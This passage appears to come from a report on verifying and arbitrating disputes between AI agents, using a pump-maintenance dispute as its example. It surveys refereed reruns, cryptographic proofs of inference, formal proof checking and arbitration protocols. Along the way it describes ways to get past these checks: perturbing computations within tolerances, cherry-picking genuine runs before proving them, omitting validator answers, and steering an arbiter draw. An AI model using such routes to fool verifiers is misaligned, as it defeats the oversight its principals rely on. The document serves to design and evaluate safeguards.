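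The companies still have to compare roots, because whoever keeps the log could show each of them a different version. They also can't use a log to discover an event that nobody entered.

Hashes also let the agents commit to their private estimates before seeing each other's. Each agent can publish the hash of its estimate first and reveal the estimate once both hashes are in. The hashed file needs to include some random digits with the estimate, since otherwise the other agent could hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches.

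None of this guarantees that an entry is true. A broken sensor with a valid key produces false readings with valid signatures, and anyone who steals the key can sign whatever they like.

### Searching for the step where two runs part

Suppose the insurer doubts that A's model gives 2% on the filed evidence, reruns it, and gets 9%. The companies now also disagree about what the program outputs. A referee who reran everything would need as much computing power as the companies have.

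Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, proposed a much cheaper procedure, called refereed delegation. A computation is a series of steps, each of which turns one state of the computer's memory into the next. Both parties start from the same state and finish in different ones, so somewhere between the two there must be a step that they enter together and leave apart. To find it in a computation of 1,048,576 steps:

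1. Both parties send the referee the fingerprint of their state after step 524,288, halfway through.
2. If the fingerprints match, the runs parted in the second half. If they differ, the runs parted in the first half.
3. The referee repeats this with the remaining half, and after 20 rounds a single step is left.
4. The referee obtains the state before that step, checks it against the fingerprint both parties gave, and reruns the one step.

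For example, if the two runs first differ at step 700,001, the fingerprints match at 524,288, differ at 786,432 and match at 655,360, so the search continues between 655,360 and 786,432. A computation 1,024 times as long would need only ten more rounds. At least one party must have given a wrong result for the step where the search ends, and the referee can show which. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a later paper by the same researchers, describes a prototype for Windows programs that they tried on commercial cloud servers.

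The referee is sure to get the correct output only if at least one party is honest, meaning it ran the agreed program and reported the result truthfully. This requires less than a majority vote does, since a vote needs most participants to be honest. Without an honest party, the procedure can fail. If both parties report the same wrong answer, there is no dispute to trigger a search. If they report different wrong answers, the referee may expose one and accept the other.

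Opponents are well suited to checking each other's runs, because a false run that helps the utility costs the insurer money. But to check a run, the insurer must be able to run A's model, and it can't if a third company owns the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and keeps them secret.

### Verde and the cost of exact reruns

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapted the procedure to machine learning, where a state can take up many gigabytes. For a model with 8 billion parameters, hashing the weights and the training software's working data takes about 15 seconds, far too long to repeat after every training step.

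Verde therefore searches in two phases. In the first, the parties save checkpoints only occasionally and send the referee all their fingerprints at once. The referee finds the first interval in which the fingerprints differ, and the parties rerun that interval with more closely spaced checkpoints. If each round divides the interval into 20 parts, five rounds are enough for 1,048,576 steps, and the parties rerun less than 6% of the training. In the second phase, the referee finds the first network operator in the disputed step, such as a matrix multiplication, whose description or fingerprints differ.

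The referee often doesn't need to calculate anything. If the parties used different operators, the referee consults the agreed model. If they used different inputs, a short Merkle proof or the record of an earlier operator shows which input was right. The referee reruns the operator only if the inputs match and the outputs differ. Rerunning it takes roughly a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

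The method treats any party with the wrong fingerprint as at fault, so honest parties must get identical results down to the last bit. Ordinary software doesn't guarantee that. Arun and colleagues wrote replacements for the standard operators that always add numbers in the same order. With these replacements, producing text on A100 chips took 58% longer for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 98% longer for an 8-billion-parameter one. On an older, smaller chip, the 1-billion-parameter model took 218% longer. Two parties also have to run everything, which doubles the computation. The replacements worked only on one chip at a time, while large models run on many.

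### False disputes between honest machines

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds after each operation. A machine that keeps three significant digits calculates 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different chips split long sums differently among thousands of parallel units, so they can get different totals.

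Such errors are harmless in most software, but a language model picks its words one at a time. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text that follows may then differ. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Yuan and colleagues that ran models under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, always choosing the most probable word. Reasoning models diverged on practically every problem within about the first 100 tokens (words or parts of words). If the utility and the insurer reran A on different machines with standard software, they would probably get different outputs and need the referee, even though neither had cheated.

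Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of operations for the network's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. In seven test cases, three types of Nvidia chip then produced results that were identical to the last bit. An earlier remedy, which reduces rounding errors but leaves the order to the chip maker's software, didn't give identical results on all three chips in any of the seven cases. The new method doesn't cover the rest of the network, so it only partly solves the problem.

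They also found a false alarm caused by the prompt rather than by arithmetic. One Llama model's standard template inserts the current date, so when their tests ran past midnight, the prompt changed and up to 37.6% of outputs seemed to depend on the chip. The shared record should therefore contain the exact text the model received, including anything the software added, and the random seed if the model samples its words.

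*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead accepts small differences. It measures how much each operator's results normally vary between four types of chip, and lets a party object only if a result falls outside that range. The search then proceeds by halves, as before. It took 11 to 13 rounds for four models, and the challenger's computation during the search was 0.39 to 1.24 times that of one pass through the model. In the tests, the measured ranges caused no disputes between honest parties.

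Tolerance also makes some cheating possible. Yao and colleagues simulated attackers who changed intermediate numbers by amounts small enough to escape detection. None changed the output under the measured ranges, but up to 2.4% succeeded on one language model under a looser limit derived from worst-case rounding. However, the stricter check ends with a vote by a small committee, most of whose members must be honest. For the pump, the two companies would have to find people they both trust, whereas the exact method only requires a referee to do multiplication.

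### Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Two other methods let the insurer check a run without having A's model. The first is trusted hardware, where the utility runs A in a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip signs a statement identifying the code it loaded. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), written by employees of Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, reports a loss on the newer B200 of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with stock settings.

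Almost anybody could afford trusted hardware at these prices. But the insurer has to trust the chip maker's design and keys, and Yao and colleagues point to side channels, which leak secrets through timing or power use. That risk is greater than in a public cloud if the sealed chip is in the utility's own building.

A zero-knowledge proof lets others check a model's output mathematically, without trusting the chip it ran on. The model's owner publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, a program produces a proof that the committed model gives this output for this input. As Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the program rewrites every operation as an equation between whole numbers. Matrix multiplications are long sums, and a protocol called sumcheck verifies a sum of 1,048,576 terms in 20 rounds, each with a random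 challenge that someone faking a proof can't predict. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the program uses a table of values, and the proof shows that every value used is in the table.

The time needed to prove a model's computation has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take about 18 days. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), this still takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as ordinary processing. A proof for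 a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 20 seconds.

In the same month, Solberg (2026) reported in *Sable* that he had proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for about 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but he measured this against his own software, so the ratio isn't directly comparable with FlashProve's. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens. It isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits open models.

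Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which can give different answers from the normal version. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the most probable token of FlashProve's version at every position. In Solberg's tests, the two versions agreed on the most probable token at 86.3% of positions. A utility that wants provable answers therefore has to run the whole-number version from the start, because if it runs the normal version and tries to prove the answer later, the mismatch will look like cheating.

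| Method | Reported extra cost | What has to hold | Can the insurer check without the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reruns (Verde) | A second run, and 58% to 98% more time per run for Llama models on A100 chips | One party is honest, and honest runs match exactly | No |
| Reruns with tolerances (TAO) | A rerun by the challenger, and 0.3% more delay for the provider | Somebody checks in time, and most of the committee is honest if it has to vote | No |
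| Trusted hardware | 1% to 8% if well configured | The chip and its keys are secure | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | 72 to 94 times the chip time | The cryptography and the checking program are sound | Yes |

A faster option is to prove only a sample of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to all of a model's intermediate values, then opens only those along a path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof. But tampering outside the opened path can go unnoticed, so the method suits routine spot checks better than a single dispute over $1,000,000.

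Cost is hardly an obstacle for a decision like the pump's. At Solberg's price, proofs for ten 4,096-token runs of A would cost 64 cents, while stopping the pump costs $40,000. The bigger problem is what the proofs cover. By default, FlashProve checks one token of the reply. Solberg points out that even if every token is checked, a reply that somebody cut short passes as a shorter reply, so A's reply could lose its caveats. A also consults logs and other tools between its calls to the model, and a proof about the model doesn't cover those.

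The utility could even make a hundred genuine runs, discard those that came out above 4%, and prove ten of the rest. Sable offers a way to prevent this, because its random choices can depend on a number the client supplies. If the insurer supplies ten such numbers after the two companies have fixed the prompt, the utility has to prove the ten runs that use them.

### Proof checkers as referees

In mathematics, and for some software, a program can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, regardless of who wrote the proof. In the proof assistant Lean, for example, people or AI systems write a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks each step against fixed rules of logic. A and B could therefore accept a proof from each other, or from a stranger, without trusting anyone's reasoning.

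The agents could, for example, state that whenever the chance of failure is above 4%, stopping the pump has a lower expected cost than running it. Lean would confirm this from the agreed costs. It can't confirm that high vibration usually means a worn bearing, because this generalisation about machines has exceptions. The agents would have to enter it as an assumption, and if the assumption is wrong, conclusions proved from it may be wrong too.

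The remaining dispute is over whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose the companies require a proof that the pump's controller always stops the pump when both sensors read above 7. A controller that never lets the pump run satisfies this requirement. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because if the statement assumes a reading that is both above 7 and below 4, Lean will accept a proof of anything, including that the pump is safe.

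Anthropic proved the security properties of its FlashProve system in Lean, but according to Help Net Security, it doesn't promise that the paper, the formal protocol in Lean and the code that actually runs all match. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper. The release includes a slow verifier written in Lean, which provably accepts only what the security theorem covers, and a fast one in C++, which has no such guarantee. The two gave the same result on every test proof, but tests can miss a case that an attacker would look for.

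Formal proof still leaves the companies much less to argue about. A proof may run to thousands of lines, but people only need to read the statement and its definitions, which may fit on a page. The companies can also test the statement before relying on it, by asking for proofs that a healthy pump is allowed to run and that a failing one has to stop. The always-off controller fails the first test. Contracts for a report or design often include no formal statement to check, so somebody has to judge whether the delivered work satisfies them.

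### The four questions at the pump

Suppose both companies do everything right. The sensor signed the reading of 11 mm/s, the log is intact, and a proof shows that B's model gives 20% on this evidence. A proof checker confirms that the pump should stop if 20% is correct. On the utility's side, an outside service stamped the technician's report three weeks ago, a proof shows that A's model gives 2%, and running the pump follows from that figure.

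All the proofs are valid, and the agents still disagree, because no proof about a computation shows whether the sensor works today. Only a test can show that, so the technician should test the sensor before anyone pays for a proof. Proofs of the runs become useful if the parties dispute how the agents were run, for instance if A's estimate stays at 2% after the sensor passes its test and the insurer suspects that the utility has changed the prompt.

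The technician's result also needs a signature and a timestamp, which will show who reported it and when, but not whether the technician measured the right bearing. If the sensor is stuck at 11, it will sign the same number again at 14:00, and every proof that starts from that number will still be valid.

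## Adjudication, appeal and human decision

Suppose the technician can't reach the pump before 14:00. A and B have shared their evidence, every signature is valid, and they still disagree about whether the sensor works. An arbiter then has to decide for them. This can be a program, AI system, panel or person authorised to issue a binding decision. The arbiter's authority comes from the two principals, who should agree on the arbiter and the procedure before any dispute, when neither knows which side it will be on.

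### The procedure

The steps below resemble those of ordinary commercial arbitration. The times are invented.

| Step | What happens | At the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | One principal states the disputed action, the crux and the remedy it wants | 12:00: the insurer asks for a stop |
| Notice | The other principal receives the filing and can answer it | 12:05: the utility confirms receipt |
| Evidence deadline | Both sides finish adding evidence to the shared record | 13:30 |
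| Interim safe default | The default takes effect if there is no ruling yet | 14:00 |
| Decision with reasons | The arbiter rules and names the premises and evidence it accepted | By 20:00 |
| Appeal | A different arbiter reviews the ruling | Within 48 hours |
| Enforcement | The ruling takes effect on the machine and on the money | The controller runs or stops the pump, and a deposit pays the winner |
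| Correction of the record | New entries add the ruling and any later findings | The sensor's test result, whenever it arrives |

The losing side can use the arbiter's reasons to work out what to contest. If the arbiter writes only "stop", the utility can't tell whether it lost because of its claim about the sensor or its claim about how vibration affects a bearing. An AI arbiter's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the principals can rerun the arbiter with the disputed premise reversed and see whether the ruling changes.

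Appeals in urgent cases mostly decide who pays and what goes on the record. By the time anyone hears an appeal about whether to stop a pump, the pump has stood still for hours or has broken down. If a technician finds the next day that the sensor used in the ruling was faulty, the payment can stay final, but a new entry should mark the premise as false. Otherwise a later arbiter may cite the ruling as evidence that the sensor works.

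### Choosing the safe default

The operator can restart a stopped pump once the ruling arrives, while no ruling can undo a breakdown. That favours stopping, but the length of the wait matters too. Suppose $16,000 of the $40,000 goes on shutting down and restarting, and the rest accrues at $1,000 an hour. If the risk of failure spreads evenly over the day, running for *h* hours costs *p* × (*h*/24) × $1,000,000 on average, where *p* is the chance of failure within a day. Stopping is cheaper when

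*p* > 24 × (16,000 + 1,000*h*) / (1,000,000*h*).

| Wait for a ruling | Cost of stopping | Stopping is cheaper if the daily chance of failure exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $17,000 | 40.8% |
| 6 hours | $22,000 | 8.8% |
| 24 hours | $40,000 | 4% |

For a one-hour wait, the pump should keep running even if B is right. For a six-hour wait, it should stop if the probability is B's 20%, but not if it is A's 2%. The principals have no agreed probability, since that is what the dispute is about, so they need to choose a figure for this purpose in advance. At the plain average of 11%, stopping is cheaper for any wait longer than about four and a half hours. The table somewhat overstates the cost of stopping, because the shutdown money isn't wasted if the arbiter later orders a stop anyway.

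A default also gives one side a reason to stall. If the pump stays off until the ruling, the insurer loses nothing by delaying. The insurer could therefore deposit $22,000 for the six hours, which the utility would receive if the arbiter finds that the pump should have run. US courts similarly ask a party that wants an interim order to provide security.

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol for disputes over transactions between AI agents, has the same problem. The April version required an automatic refund to the buyer if the arbiters missed their deadline, so a buyer with a weak case could win by keeping the arbiters busy. The September version recommends holding the money and assigning new arbiters, but its table of settings still lists the automatic refund, so two programmers could build different systems from the same document.

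The principals need one default for the pump and another for the money until the dispute is resolved. The money can be held in an account that neither side controls, but the pump has no comparable neutral state.

### Program, AI judge, panel or person

| Arbiter | Consistency | Speed | Unforeseen cases | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Same ruling for the same input | Usually under a second | Applies its rule anyway, or stops | Whatever its author and its inputs bring in |
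| One AI judge | Can vary with wording, order and chance | Seconds to minutes | Can consider them, sometimes badly | Length of argument, and deference to what both sides accept |
| Panel of different models | Usually steadier than one judge | Minutes | As for one judge | Errors that the models share |
| Human | Varies between people and over time | Hours or days | Best, given time and expertise | Trust in fluent answers, and fatigue |

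A fixed program, such as Cognizant's bargaining arbiter, is the best choice for a question that the principals have already reduced to a formula, but it could not determine whether a three-week-old report about a sensor is still accurate.

In debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, weak AI judges favoured long criticisms and hardly ever overruled an answer that both advisers shared. The order of the arguments may also bias a judge, since Laddha and colleagues found that agents mostly obeyed the first of two conflicting instructions in a message. They tested instructions rather than arguments, but the principals can easily check their own judge for this bias by having it read each case twice, once with each side first.

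Suppose the judge changes its verdict in 20% of cases when it reads the two answers in the opposite order. One of the two verdicts in each of those cases must be wrong, so a judge that reads every case once, in random order, would be wrong at least 10% of the time. Cases where the verdict changes with the order should go to another arbiter.

Panels help less than their size suggests, because models share many of their mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested three frontier judges and found that their majority vote did only slightly better than the average individual judge in one set of comparisons, and slightly worse in another.

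Shared mistakes also limit what an appeal can correct. Suppose each arbiter is right 80% of the time and errors are independent. A majority of three arbiters is then right 89.6% of the time. If the losing side always appeals to five new arbiters, and four of them must agree to overturn a ruling, they overturn 73.7% of wrong rulings and 0.7% of right ones, so the final ruling is right 96.7% of the time. If all eight arbiters always err together, the final ruling is right only 80% of the time. An appeal from a panel of models should therefore go to people, or at least to a judge with access to new evidence.

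### A draft protocol for disputes

Stone starts from the fact that a valid cryptographic proof shows what an agent did but not whether that satisfied the contract. In his example, a small business sends its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland. The booking record is intact and every signature is valid, even though the agent booked a room in Maine and the business meant Oregon.

The protocol therefore sorts disputes into two classes. Code settles "cryptographic" disputes, such as a broken chain of records, an expired authority or an action outside the agent's mandate. Arbiters settle "semantic" disputes, which concern poor quality, ambiguous terms, lateness or unfitness for purpose. The line between the classes is not always clear. Stone counts a contradiction between the record and outside data as cryptographic and forbids sending it to arbitration. A conflict between a hand-held meter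 and the pump's sensor might fall into this class, although code can't tell which instrument is wrong.

An agent may only flag a problem. Its principal, or a delegate whom the principal named beforehand, has to file the dispute and pay a fee. The dispute then passes through these states:

1. FLAGGED: an agent has reported a problem. This step is optional.
2. FILED: a principal has made a binding claim.
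3. ASSIGNED: the case has its arbiters.
4. EVIDENCE_OPEN: both sides submit files, each carrying the fingerprint of the previous entry. The limit is 20 files and 10 MB in total, which a raw vibration recording could easily exceed.
5. UNDER_REVIEW: the arbiters deliberate.
6. RULED: the ruling has a signature.
7. SETTLED: the payment system has carried it out.

A case can also end as WITHDRAWN or EXPIRED. A ruling never overwrites the original record, and older entries stay readable. Software that checks the record gives precedence to the latest valid ruling.

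Disputes worth up to $1,000 can go to a panel of AI arbiters, who have four hours to decide. Larger disputes go to people, who have 24 hours. An appeal goes to five arbiters instead of three, and its outcome is final. In both cases the arbiters can give the money to the seller, return it to the buyer or split it.

Stone's panel splits the hotel money 70 to 30 in favour of the buyer, a business, which gets back $175 but loses half of its $25 filing fee. The panel finds that the buyer's agent made a reasonable choice, because the order named no state. Yet the hotel loses most of the price, even though it supplied the room the agent had booked. The example shows how the protocol moves money, but the arbiters' reasoning is unconvincing.

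The protocol would be too slow for the pump case and could only distribute money. Human arbiters could take until the next day, and they cannot order the utility to stop a machine. They could decide afterwards who should bear the $40,000. The filing fee would be $1,000, the maximum. An appeal costs one and a half times that, or $1,500, but the draft's message format rejects any fee above $1,000.

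The draft includes a short program that anyone can use to check a ruling and calculate the payment. It confirms that the ruling belongs to the case and that an accredited arbiter signed it, but it doesn't assess whether the ruling is sensible. As printed, it checks only one arbiter's signature, so it wouldn't show whether the rest of the panel agreed.

These faults matter less in a proposal like this one than they would in a working system. Stone, of the company SwarmSync.AI, submitted version 01 as an informational document on 4 September 2026, and it expires on 8 March 2027. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has not endorsed it. In July 2026, the IETF's *Ben Stone* profile page listed eight active drafts and no published RFCs, the series that contains internet standards.

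Nobody appears to have published an implementation, and the draft reports no use. Stone requires a 90-day trial before any release and lists what could go wrong during the trial. The main risk is that people won't write orders precise enough for code to check. He says about 40% of cases at Kleros, a decentralised arbitration service, depend on ambiguous terms, but he cites no study for the figure.

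### Letting a result stand unless somebody bets against it

A bonded challenge system avoids most rulings because a result stands unless someone challenges it within a set time. Whoever reports a result and whoever challenges it must each deposit money, called a bond, and the loser of the dispute forfeits its bond to the winner. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, the developers of AgentChain describe their own system of this kind for computing tasks. They say it uses an eight-way version of refereed delegation to narrow a dispute over four billion steps to a single step in 11 rounds.

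For the pump, suppose the utility reports that A's model gives 2% on the filed evidence, and deposits $10,000. A challenger has to match the deposit and spend $500 on rerunning the model. If *q* is the chance that the challenge succeeds, it pays when

10,000*q* − 10,000(1 − *q*) − 500 > 0, which means *q* > 52.5%.

The insurer has more to gain than the bond. If overturning the result gets the pump stopped, the insurer also avoids an expected loss of $200,000 by B's estimate. A challenge then pays when

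210,000*q* − 10,000(1 − *q*) − 500 > 0, which means *q* > 4.8%.

A bond that deters a stranger from making a doubtful challenge hardly restrains a party with a stake in the outcome. Stone's filing fee has the same weakness. Leaving aside the arbiters' pay, a company that pays $1,000 to claim $40,000 gains on average if its chance of winning is above 2.4%. Stone would also cap each principal's filings at 0.5% of its transactions over 30 days. Taken literally, that bars any principal with fewer than 200 transactions in that period from filing.

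Outside checkers must pay for a check before they know whether anything is wrong. If a $500 rerun always exposes a false result and earns the checker a $10,000 bond, checking is profitable only when more than 5% of results are false. When cheating is rarer than that, outside checkers stop checking, and cheating becomes safe again. To keep them checking, the system's designers can pay them a retainer or plant known errors for them to find.

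A larger bond deters false results and increases the incentive to check for them. If the utility gains $40,000 from a false result, a $10,000 bond deters it only if the chance of being caught is above 80%. With a $100,000 bond, that threshold falls to about 29%, and checking pays even if only one result in 200 is false. But if challengers have to match the bond, a small company may be unable to afford a challenge that it would probably win.

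This works when a referee can repeat the disputed computation. Repeating a computation can't settle whether the vibration is real, so a technician or an arbiter would still have to decide a bonded challenge about it.

### The state of ERC-8004 validation

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a common place on the Ethereum blockchain to publish checks of this kind. The proposal, still a draft in April 2026, describes three public registries, for agents' identities, client feedback and validation. To use the validation registry, an agent's owner names a validator and publishes a fingerprint of the evidence, and the validator responds with a score from 0 to 100. The registry stores the score but leaves rewards and penalties to outside systems, so it can record the outcome of a bonded challenge that is run elsewhere.

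The agent's owner picks the validator, which is a serious weakness in a dispute. The utility could choose a friendly validator to approve A's result. The insurer would have to insist on a validator that both companies had accepted.

The validation registry had also barely been put into practice by mid-2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined three blockchains up to 13 May and found no confirmed deployment of the registry for real transactions. The identity and feedback registries were live, with more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15% of these, depending on the chain, had a valid file and a working service behind it. In the *ERC-8004* forum thread, one developer refers to people still revising the validation registry.

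The feedback is too unreliable to replace validation or to help principals find an arbiter with a good record. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as coordinated fakes, and calculated that fabricating or ruining a reputation typically cost less than six cents. On the Base chain, removing the suspect reviews left 87% of the rated agents with no valid feedback.

A draft extension, *ERC-8294*, would let a client ask for several validators from different operators instead of trusting one. Different operators may still run the same model and share its mistakes. Another problem, raised in the discussion of the draft, is that the program that collects the signed answers can leave some out without the published bundle showing it. If two validators approved A's result and three rejected it, a dishonest collector could publish only the approvals. One remedy proposed there is for validators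 to publish their answers independently before the program collects them.

### What to show the person who decides

Handing the dispute to a person helps only if that person can do something with it. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests for approval wear people down, and that escalation fails when the person lacks context, time or expertise. A duty manager who gets two long transcripts at 13:50 will probably follow whichever agent writes better. One page would be more useful:

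| Item | Entry for the pump |
|---|---|
| Crux | Is the 09:40 vibration reading real? If it is, both agents put the chance of failure at 21%; if not, at 1% |
| What each side lacks | A has no evidence that the sensor is still faulty; B has none that it works |
| Cost of each error | Stopping a sound pump costs $40,000; a breakdown costs $1,000,000 |
| Question to answer | Is the chance that the reading is real above 15%? |
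| Time left | 10 minutes, after which the operator stops the pump by default |

The 15% is the break-even point from the earlier calculation of the crux. Using it means the manager doesn't have to estimate the chance of failure, and someone who knows the sensor may be able to answer the question immediately. It would also make sense for the manager to answer before seeing which agent supports which option.

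There is little direct evidence on how people decide between conflicting AI systems, apart from the experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which reading a debate improved people's judgments. The closest study of a practical decision is by Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026, *EJAI*), who looked at local disputes over data centres. They first gave ten people a map and documents, and gave half of them an AI assistant as well. Those with the assistant mostly accepted its answers without checking the sources, while the others filled the gaps with assumptions.

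The researchers then built a system in which two AI characters, an environmental advocate and a corporate executive, argue from the same evidence. Each has to cite sources, admit what is missing and challenge the other without seeking consensus. Fifteen people used this system, a map alone and a single chatbot to prepare for a simulated town meeting. Many recommended approval only under conditions, such as a duty to disclose water use. Some checked the characters' claims carefully but took the map's figures as official, and some found the characters simplistic or biased.

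Fifteen people are too few to support firm conclusions, and the question had no correct answer to score them against. The characters were also built to disagree and saw identical evidence, unlike A and B. A separate test of the system on 21 queries is more relevant to the pump case. The executive character alone addressed 85% of the points it should have covered, because it left out some evidence that conflicted with its priorities. Exchanges between the two characters covered 96% to 100%. So neither A nor B should write the manager's page alone. A program can fill in most of it from the shared record, and both agents can mark what is missing.

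Some disputes shouldn't end in a single view. Mirsky and colleagues point out that people may legitimately rank values differently, and that a single recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed. The pump still has to run or stop, but the arbiters can record in the ruling that they split three to two because they disagreed about how much a water shortage matters. Stone's format for rulings has one verdict, one set of reasons and no field for a minority opinion. Adding one would take very little work, and the principals would learn from it that the next case could go the other way.

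### Who appoints the arbiter and who pays for mistakes

If one company appoints the arbiter, the other has little reason to accept the ruling. A common solution in arbitration is for each side to name one arbiter and for those two to name a third. If the arbiters are AI systems, the companies should also check which model each one runs on, because an arbiter built on the same model as one side's system may make the same mistakes, even if it is honest.

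In Stone's protocol, SwarmSync chooses the pool of arbiters, and a verifiable random draw picks among them, so anyone can check afterwards that the draw was genuine. But the draw uses a secret key, and Stone doesn't specify in the draft who holds it. Because the draw depends on the text of the filing, a party with access to the key could reword its claim until it got the arbiters it wanted. Stone acknowledges that a single operator could come to dominate the pool.

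Responsibility has to rest with someone who can pay. Stone makes only the principals, not their agents, parties to a dispute. If the arbiter lets the pump run and it breaks, the simplest rule is that the insurer pays, since it insured that risk. A company that filed false evidence should pay instead.

Making the arbiter liable for honest mistakes would drive arbiters away. At Stone's rate of 2%, an arbiter earns $800 from a $40,000 dispute. If one ruling in 1,250 such disputes were wrong and led to a $1,000,000 claim, the claim would use up the fees from all of them. The arbiter's provider could reasonably be liable for breaches of procedure, such as ignoring evidence that arrived on time.

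A party that refuses to take part shouldn't be able to block the ruling. Once the record proves that the party received notice, the arbiter can decide on the evidence filed. A refusal to pay matters little if the money is already on deposit.

A utility that keeps the pump running after the arbiter has ordered a stop is harder to deal with. The contract could end the insurer's cover for a breakdown in that case. That protects the insurer, provided the utility can cover the $1,000,000 loss itself, but it may not stop the pump. On A's estimate of a 2% chance of breakdown, running the pump would cost the utility $20,000 on average, less than the $40,000 cost of stopping. A penalty of more than $20,000 for defying the ruling would make stopping cheaper. The companies could also put the switch under a controller that carries out signed rulings, with a manual override for emergencies and a record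 of whoever uses it.

Beyond that, the winner has to go to court. In April, Stone claimed that his arbitration agreement met the requirements of the US Federal Arbitration Act. The September version still calls it a written agreement under the Act, but adds that enforceability depends on the jurisdiction and the facts. Stone also forbids adopters to present the protocol as a guarantee that a court will enforce arbitration. The Act lets courts set aside an award for corruption, evident partiality or a refusal to hear material evidence. The principals therefore need to keep proof of notice, the complete evidence and the terms of the arbiter's appointment, even if they don't expect to use them.
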